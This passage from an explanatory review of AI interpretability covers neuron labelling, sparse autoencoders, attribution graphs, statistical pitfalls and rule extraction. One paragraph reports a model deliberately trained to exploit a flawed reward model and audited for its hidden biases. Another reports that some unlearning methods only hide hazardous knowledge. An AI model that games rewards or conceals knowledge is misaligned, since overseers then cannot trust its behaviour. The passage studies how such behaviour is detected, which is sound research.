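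| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Passed the statistical test | Different labels that passed, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best because it produced the most distinct labels. Its lead is smaller than this suggests, since their detailed results contain 18 distinct labels from concept induction and 14 from GPT-4, and GPT-4 successfully labelled more neurons. Many of GPT-4's labels were scene names such as "Bathroom", which are not very informative about a network trained to recognise bathrooms. But repeating a label is not a mistake if several neurons respond to the same thing. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

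Another argument for concept induction is that people can check the reasoning behind a label, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are opaque. Being able to check the reasoning does not guarantee that the label is right.

### What the group has reported since

Ereshi Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), from the same group, repeated the study with an automated pipeline and other choices of scenes, and report comparable results in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*. Sen Sarma, Ereshi Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) used another image collection and a different network in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test. Six of the 32 neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise.

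The group also had 265 crowd workers compare lists of concepts meant to distinguish two groups of photographs (*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026). The workers preferred human-written lists to ECII's in 83% of choices and GPT-4's lists to ECII's in 63%. In one case, ECII named objects in the pictures but did not identify the scene as a bakery. The task involved no neural network, so it measured how well the lists described photographs, not whether anyone understood a model. Still, the results suggest that logical labels do not automatically make sense to outsiders.

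### Labels that fit without describing

Few images activate a neuron to 80% of its maximum, so the positive set is usually much smaller than the negative set. This makes high coverage easy to achieve. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a label that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.99. In the 2024 study, every label listed had a coverage of at least 0.961. Neuron 60's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images found with it activated the neuron.

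Confirming labels on new images is stricter, but a label can still pass if the objects it names only tend to appear alongside whatever activates the neuron. One neuron in the 2026 scene network has the confirmed label "broccoli, cheese". The network distinguishes kitchens from highways, so the neuron may well respond to kitchens or dining tables in general.

Neurons also respond to images that don't show the concept they are labeled with. Neuron 43 in the 2024 study activated for 95.5% of images of a central reservation (the strip that divides a highway), but also for 85.0% of other images. According to the study's captions, these percentages include only activations above 80% of a neuron's maximum. But Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, list the same percentages for any activation above zero, a much weaker requirement.

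In that follow-up, they attach an error margin to each label. For example, 12.4% of images without a buffet activated the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum, and they infer that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron with the share of detections that are wrong. Among 1,000 images of which 10 show a buffet, about 123 of the other 990 would activate the neuron, so at least 92% of its detections would be wrong. The group's online demonstrator, ConceptLens, presents these margins as a measure of confidence, which could seriously mislead users.

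Looking at several neurons together works better than looking at one. Single "skyscraper" neurons responded to 52% to 70% of images without skyscrapers. Four neurons were all active for only 13% of such images, but for 81% of images with skyscrapers.

Even an accurate label describes only when a neuron is active. Neither the confirmation step nor the statistical test alters the neuron's activity to see whether the network's answer changes. TCAV at least measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in hidden activity in the direction of a concept.

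### Concepts nobody listed

Kim and colleagues accept that no method of this kind can cover every human concept. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint pattern that affects the diagnosis, TCAV will miss it unless somebody thinks to test for it. When the list of concepts is incomplete, Koh and colleagues suggest also passing the image directly to f, but they warn that correcting a concept then works less reliably, because f may still draw on information about that concept from the image.

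Even a hierarchy of two million classes does not fully solve this problem, because ECII can use only classes connected to the objects that annotators listed. The crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated, so the neuron may respond partly to the look of a photograph, which a list of objects would not include. With sparse autoencoders, which the section "Neurons, features and circuits inside the network" covers, researchers look for patterns first and name them afterwards.

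*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Ereshi Akkamahadevi, 2026) replaced object names with measured properties of images, such as edges and texture. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairings, 27.4% held up on new images. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. This extends the method to layers where object names fit poorly. The output is still symbolic, but its vocabulary now suits experts, and a farmer would not know what a "Gabor texture" is.

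### The cost of annotation

Concept bottleneck models usually need concept labels for their training images, but they can also need fewer images, which partly offsets the work of labeling. On knee X-rays, one bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary network.

To calculate their error margins, Dalal and colleagues had crowd workers add missing labels to 1,050 images. They divided the images into 35 batches and paid five workers $5 each per batch, or $875 in total. This was cheap, but the workers only had to recognise things like pillows and skyscrapers. Labelling bone spurs requires a radiologist, and the group lists annotation cost as a limitation of its method.

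## Neurons, features and circuits inside the network

A label such as "cross walk" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the network uses that activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by reverse-engineering the trained network, as a programmer might do with software whose source code has been lost. They try to work out what each piece does and how the pieces produce the output. They hope to find circuits, which are groups of components whose connections carry out one recognisable computation.

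### The loan network as a circuit

The loan network is a single circuit with two parts. Neuron A switches on when the total 2I + P + S exceeds 2, and its activation is the excess. Neuron B does the same with a threshold of 3. The network subtracts B's activation from A's, so its output is the amount by which the total exceeds 2, capped at 1.

Researchers test an account like this by intervening on the network. They set a component to a chosen value, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

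| Applicants | Normal output | A forced to 0 | B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The account predicts every entry exactly and correctly describes the steps in between, which the rule "I and (P or S)" does not. But it isn't stated in terms of lending. To get the rule from it, a reader has to notice that yes/no answers give whole-number totals, so approval requires at least 3, and then work out which answers add up to 3 or more. An engineer can do this in a minute, but a loan officer who doesn't read formulas can't, and even the engineer couldn't do it for a network with millions of neurons.

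### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. Its best-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things.

For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons gives each concept a combination of neurons instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can record three topics if articles about tax activate the first neuron, articles about tennis activate the second, and articles about volcanoes activate both. Later neurons can still tell the topics apart by computing ReLU(first − second) for tax, ReLU(second − first) for tennis, and ReLU(first + second − 1) for volcanoes.

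This works as long as the topics don't appear in the same text. An article about a tennis player's taxes would activate the neurons in the same way as one about volcanoes. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so such confusion may be rare enough to justify using fewer neurons. But a researcher who studies only the first neuron will see it respond to both tax and volcanoes, and won't know what it is for.

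However, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they could arise. One is that the network stores concepts in directions that don't line up with its neurons. If tax had the activations (1, 1) and tennis had (1, −1), both neurons would help represent both topics, even though there are as many neurons as topics and the topics don't interfere with each other.

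### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are spread over combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations, x, from a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_d usually have length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_d.

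An article about volcanoes has the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild them as tax plus tennis, each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A separate feature pointing in the direction (1, 1) needs a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ and training favours it. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate the feature most and names it.

Researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, but the set had some gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that filled these gaps, and to split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

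But an autoencoder only approximates a layer, much as LIME's linear model approximates a whole network, and the approximation can be poor. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single point in a language model usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Christopher Potts of Stanford University complains in *Methodological disaster zone* that training autoencoders is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench.

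### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Like other transformers, the model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layers of neurons process the information at each token, and attention layers move information between tokens.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues investigated as follows:

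1. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the layers of neurons do. It had 30 million features.
2. They ran the prompt, recorded the active features, and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder and the real model.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are contributions.
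4. They removed the nodes and arrows that contributed little.
5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand, for example under "Texas".

In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin", partly through a group of features called "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

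The graph describes the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is the most persuasive, because memorising "Dallas, Austin" would not explain it.

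Lindsey and colleagues don't give a percentage for how much of the computation this graph leaves out, but they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Pruning and grouping remove more detail. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which isn't clear from the label. The graph may even contain indirect effects that don't exist in the real model. These limits apply even when the method works, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

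### The dispute over clean neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of AI models, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned single neurons for bad reasons. The essay is partly a retraction, because he had helped find the evidence that made superposition popular.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would predict. He now thinks that the messy late layers came from architectural faults and weak tools,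 and that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

Cammarata's most quoted figure is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model whose neurons can have positive or negative activations. He counts each sign separately as a "pole". From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

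These two percentages can't be compared directly, because the model, the tools and what was counted all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the newer one is rough and depends on the layer, how many weak activations one includes, and what one regards as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, but it also responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata would have preferred to give no score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

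The weakest part of the count is probably what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs that develop from its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The progression makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron develop. But with enough such steps, an ingenious observer could connect almost any two jobs, so the claim needs tests that don't depend on the observer's judgement.

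In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In a model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and switched off the rest, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

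Goodfire has an interest in the result. OpenAI has discussed buying the company or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. But other researchers have found similar results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. For those features, the neuron's activation alone predicted when the feature was active, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the features that take a lot of compute to learn may therefore be copies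 of existing neurons.

Most objections concern what follows from this. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same rise in loss. Larger models did need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have so many more neurons. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had one clear job, nobody could read them all to explain one token. Another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), points out that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. It suggests testing on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, since unexpected behaviour is the reason for doing this research.

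Three established researchers were also unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and he objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

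Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's working anyone can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many neuron poles have a recognisable function. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The curve detectors that autoencoders found in InceptionV1 suggest that combinations matter at least sometimes. Still, the November results make it hard to keep assuming that single neurons are hopeless to interpret, and anyone who trains an autoencoder now should check whether the neurons would have worked just as well.

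### Dead salmon

Whichever unit researchers study, they can find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions in parts of the salmon's brain, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, along with more serious ones.

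The paper collects cases in which a method produced a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. Some heatmaps survive the randomised-weights test, autoencoders have found features that look interpretable in untrained language models, and circuit searches have found circuits in random networks. The paper also reports a small experiment that ran BERT, an older language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Several components of the activations correlated with the answer, though according to the paper a standard correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove these correlations. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance.

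The classifier's success is more troubling because the random network computes nothing about sentiment. Its activations still carry information about the words it receives, and a classifier can learn to recognise positive reviews from that information. A researcher who got the same result from a trained network might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to judge reviews.

The first step in the proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and accept a finding only if the trained network clearly does better. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the conventional 0.05 threshold, because the smallest p-value they allow is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also use milder controls, such as randomising one part of the network or shuffling the labels. They should report how much an explanation varies with the data and the settings, and report all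 the explanations if several fit equally well.

The paper calls the comparison with random networks a weak test, because an explanation can pass it without being the only one. Suppose a bank runs two identical copies of the loan network and approves anyone whom either copy approves. Switching off either copy alone changes no decisions, so a careless researcher would conclude that neither matters, although switching off both would stop all lending. Each copy is a complete circuit for every approval, and no evidence could show that one of them is the real one. Large networks contain a lot of redundancy, and the paper cites studies that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Richer interventions, such as switching off several components together, can rule out some circuits but don't always leave only one.

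The paper argues, fairly it seems, that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without any general theory of statistics. Its advice also applies to the dispute over clean neurons. Tigges and colleagues include baselines made from random directions, which helps, but the 90% figure would be more informative alongside the result of the same audit on a randomised Qwen3-32B.

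### What developers gain

Insiders already have fairly good practical reasons to study neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead, which a developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily miss.

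*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out another practical advantage of neurons. Researchers can measure them directly, without a second trained model, and a developer can repeat the same measurement on a later version of the network and compare the results.

Attribution graphs have also exposed hidden behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to do what a flawed scoring system rewarded, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They found that features representing the system's biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. But they warn that their method could well miss a dangerous computation, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety.

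### Plain-language labels

These findings don't help a loan officer unless someone translates them into plain language, and developers now use language models to do this. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a language model designed to have readable neurons, uses a typical procedure. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of them. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new examples into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. Its average accuracy over 100 neurons was 0.866. This was 43% higher than the accuracy for a comparable conventional model, which must therefore have been about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

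Here an AI model both writes the description and takes the test, so the score doesn't measure what a person would learn. People would probably understand the wording, though. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares descriptions by Google's model Gemma with those of people in a survey. For one image neuron, Gemma wrote about the texture, knots and twists of tree branches, and most of the people quoted also mentioned branches or twigs. One person wondered whether the neuron had more to do with the habitat or size of the bird in the pictures.

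A more serious problem is that such labels usually describe what activates a neuron and omit what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John. In the loan network, a correct label for neuron B would be "applicants with income, a clean record and savings". A loan officer would assume that B counts in the applicant's favour, but the network subtracts it.

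Concept induction mislabelled neuron A by relying on its strongest activation. A language model that did the same might write "applicants with all three qualifications", which is also wrong. A program that also considered weaker activations could write "applicants with steady income and either a clean record or savings". This is the lending rule in words any loan officer understands, and she would not have to derive it herself. But the two labels look equally convincing, so she would have to test them on real applicants to find out which was right.

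Anyone can follow the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in a large model's graph, but only because researchers chose the prompt, pruned the graph, grouped the features and tested the result. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw graphs "not particularly useful" without a special interface, which takes time to learn. They report that the main mechanisms can become visible in under ten minutes "to a trained eye", and that the overall picture usually takes an hour or two. An outsider who receives the finished diagram has to trust the researchers who drew it, because she can't judge from the labels what the pruning and the error nodes have left out.

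## Rules extracted from networks and rules built into them

A loan officer can check a rule by trying it on the next applicant, which she can't do with a circuit diagram. Banks, hospitals and tax offices already write their policies as rules, and the first AI systems with an explanation facility also used rules.

### MYCIN and its missing reasons

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. It used if-then rules from medical experts instead of a neural network, and most of the rules included a number for the strength of the evidence. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that doctors would find the same display useful in English.

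*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions, the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, are already settled. Under that rule, if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again brings up the rule that depends on the family. HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program established the organism's staining, it cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

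MYCIN's explanations were faithful almost by construction, because the program printed the rules it was running. But when William Clancey tried to use them to teach medical students, he found that they conveyed little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth, but MYCIN could not display this reason because nobody had put it in the program.

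Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried rules in numerical order, so the reason it asked about alcoholism before steroids could be that one rule had a lower number.

Adding the missing reasons is difficult. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed. A causal explanation also has no natural end, and the one for tetracycline soon leads to chemical bonding. He argues that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches concepts they already know, so few readers ask why black teeth are undesirable. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he added that such justifications help people see why somebody wrote a rule but don't prove it correct.

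His criticism applies more strongly to rules that come from a neural network. The expert behind the tetracycline rule could at least look up the reason for it. If a bank's network had learned "I and (P or S)" from past loans, the only reason for the rule would be that it fitted those loans.

According to *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021), displays of the rules a program used mainly served the engineers who had to check its reasoning. Rex, a later and separate program, turned an expert system's conclusion into a story for the reader. This made explanations easier to adapt to different people, but unlike MYCIN's explanations, they were not guaranteed to follow the steps the expert system had taken.

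### Eight questions or a billion

*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, sorts symbolic methods for deep networks by when they introduce symbols. Extraction derives rules from a trained network without changing it. Injection uses rules during training. Hybrids carry out symbolic steps every time they produce an output.

For the loan network, extraction needs no special algorithm. We can ask it about all eight applicants and write down the three it approves:

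(I and P and S) or (I and P and not S) or (I and not P and S)

Two of these descriptions, "I and P and S" and "I and P and not S", differ only in savings. Savings therefore make no difference to someone with income and a clean record, and the two merge into "I and P". Similarly, "I and P and S" and "I and not P and S" merge into "I and S". The result is "I and P, or I and S", which is the same as "I and (P or S)".

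This procedure doesn't use the weights, and the rule it produces always matches the network. But a network with thirty yes/no inputs would require 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) queries, which would take more than twelve days at a thousand queries a second. At the same rate, sixty inputs would take more than 36 million years.

Even with the network's answer for every input, the extracted rule might be too long to read. Its length depends heavily on the language we write it in. Suppose a network approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 30 conditions. That rule is easy to understand in English, but a list of rules that only join conditions with "and" would need one rule for each set of 15 conditions, or 155,117,520 rules.

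### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dealt with both problems in the mid-1990s. Their algorithm, TREPAN, asks the network only a selection of questions and summarises the answers as a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the network's answers, right or wrong.
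2. Start with a tree that consists of one end point, or leaf, and gives every case the same answer.
3. Choose the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network.
4. Gather at least 1,000 cases that would arrive at this leaf. If the training data contain too few, invent more by drawing a random value for each feature, and ask the network about them.
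5. Find the yes/no question that best separates the network's different answers. Then try adding conditions to it, to form a question such as "Are at least two of these three true?"
6. Split the leaf into two branches with the best question found. Close any branch on which the network gives almost all cases the same answer.
7. Repeat from step 3 until every branch is closed or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

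In step 3, TREPAN starts with the leaf where further work will improve the match most. A leaf that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04, while one that receives 10% with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on the second leaf first.

Suppose we grow a tree for the loan network using one input per question, with all eight applicants equally common. On a scale where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1, asking about income reduces the uncertainty about the decision by 0.55. Asking about either of the other inputs reduces it by only 0.05, so income comes first. The tree then needs a question about the payment record and, if that is bad, another about savings. With "at least m of n" questions, a tree could combine these two into "Does the applicant have at least one of a clean record and savings?", which is much closer to the wording of a lending policy.

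TREPAN needs no access to the network's weights, so it also works on other opaque models. Like SHAP in its usual form, it draws the invented values independently, and may therefore ask about applicants who could not exist. Craven and Shavlik measured the results on real cases that they had held back:

| Data | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned directly from the data (C4.5) | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
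|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on about one case in seven. In those cases, an explanation based on the tree would give reasons for an answer the network had not given.

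Craven and Shavlik called their trees comprehensible because they were small. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees had an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, which learned directly from the data. The reduction matters because 155 questions are hard to absorb, but they only counted questions and symbols and did not ask anyone to use the trees.

### Short rules and complete rules

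The shortest useful rule for the loan network is "approve anyone with a steady income". Its fidelity is 7/8 because it disagrees with the network only on (1,0,0). Adding "and either a clean payment record or savings" corrects that case but increases the number of inputs the reader has to consider from one to three. The correction is worthwhile here, but larger networks need many more of them.

Suppose a bank's larger network follows the full rule for 96% of applicants but has also learned forty kinds of exception, each of which applies to one applicant in a thousand. The rule alone is short and has a fidelity of 96%. A complete version would need forty more clauses, and few loan officers would read them all. If 50,000 people apply each year, the short rule will mispredict the network's decision for about 2,000 of them. These are probably the people most likely to ask for an explanation, because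 they appear to qualify but the bank refused them, or the reverse.

Stan and colleagues report that, in the research they reviewed, short rule sets miss unusual cases and larger ones become unreadable. They find that rule lists and compact trees often match a network closely on tabular data (data in rows and named columns). For images, either the number of rules grows or the rules cover only a small region around one case. Extracted rules can also go out of date when the population changes, and then they have to be extracted again.

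Another weakness of fidelity is that a rule gets full credit for matching the network's answer even when the two refuse the same person for different reasons. If one of the forty exceptions led the network to refuse an applicant who also had no steady income, the rule on the postcard would match the network's answer but give the wrong reason for it.

### Rules as a penalty during training

Developers who know in advance what a network should respect can inject it. They usually add a second term to the loss function that penalises the network during training for breaking a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the total as

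existing loss + w × semantic loss

and, up to a constant factor, the semantic loss as

−log Σ [ Π p_i × Π (1 − p_j) ]

Here p_i is the probability that the network gives to output i. For each combination of outputs that satisfies the rule, we multiply the probabilities p_i of the outputs that are true and the probabilities (1 − p_j) of those that are false, then add up these products. The sum is the probability that the rule holds if each output is drawn independently. The weight w sets how much the rule counts.

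Suppose a lending network has three outputs, "approve", "refuse" and "refer to an officer", and exactly one should be true. If it gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that exactly one is true is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.582

and the penalty is −log 0.582, or 0.54. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the network is close to approving and refusing the same person. The sum falls to 0.236 and the penalty rises to 1.44. A network that is certain of "approve" and rules out the others pays no penalty, even if it should have refused. The ordinary loss deals with that mistake.

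Xu and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a network had to find the shortest path through a small grid. Without the penalty, only 7% of its outputs formed a valid path between the right points. With it, 70% did, and the share of entirely correct answers rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. The other 30% of outputs still broke the rule, because a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. Stan and colleagues point out that only constraints built into the structure of a network can guarantee that it obeys a rule. They add that a heavily weighted penalty can reduce accuracy if the rule is incomplete or wrong.

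Injection also explains less than extraction. If a bank could guarantee that its network never approves anyone without a steady income, every applicant and loan officer would understand the guarantee. It would explain why the network refused (0,1,1). But it would not explain why the network approved (1,1,0), because the rest of the computation would still be opaque.

### From a picture to a program

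In a hybrid, the symbolic part produces the answer. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built one that answers questions about pictures of simple solids such as cubes, balls and cylinders. Suppose a picture shows a large grey cylinder with a small red cube to its left and a small blue ball to its right, and the question is "What colour is the object to the left of the large cylinder?" The system handles it roughly like this:

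1. One neural network finds the three objects and labels the size, colour, material and shape of each. Another estimates their positions. The picture is now a table with three rows.
2. A third network translates the question into a program: keep the large objects, keep the cylinders, find what is to the left, report its colour.
3. Ordinary software runs the program on the table. The first two commands leave the grey cylinder, the next finds the red cube, and the last returns "red".

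The table and the program are the explanation, and anybody can check them against the picture. If the system had answered "blue", a reader could see whether it had misclassified the cube's colour or searched to the right instead of the left. A heatmap over the cube would not distinguish these errors.

Yi and colleagues needed only 270 questions with a correct program attached, along with 4,000 labelled pictures and many questions with just the answer. The system answered 99.8% of the test questions correctly, more than people (92.6%) or any of the neural systems they compared it with, so making it readable did not reduce accuracy here. But the task was easier than answering questions about family photographs, because the pictures were computer-generated, with a short list of possible shapes and colours, and the software had a command for every operation the questions required.

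Yi and colleagues' comparison with an earlier system also shows that a readable program can be misleading. Like theirs, the earlier system translated questions into programs, but it ran them with a neural network and tended to produce long, wrong programs that led to the right answer. Even after training on 9,000 annotated programs, it recovered the correct program only about half the time. Yi and colleagues' system has a similar but smaller defect. If two neighbouring commands in a program don't fit together, it picks an answer at random, so the program doesn't explain that answer.

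*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connects a network to logical proofs instead of a program. The network reads handwritten digits, and a written rule adds them. If the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and the second an 80% chance of being a 5, the proof "3 + 5 = 8" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Any other pair of digits that adds up to 8 contributes its own proof. During training, the developers supply only the correct sums. The error passes back through the logic and adjusts the digit reader, which never receives a label for an individual digit. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the training data doesn't directly specify what the symbols mean.

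### What the symbols refer to

A patient can follow the rule "if there is a tumour larger than two centimetres, refer the patient to a surgeon" as easily as a doctor can. But if a neural network decides whether a scan shows a tumour, the rule is only as clear as that network. If the network responded to a marker in the corner of the scan, the hospital would still print "tumour larger than two centimetres", and the reader would have no reason to doubt it. Somebody would have to go back to heatmaps or the study of neurons to find out what the network detects when it reports a tumour.

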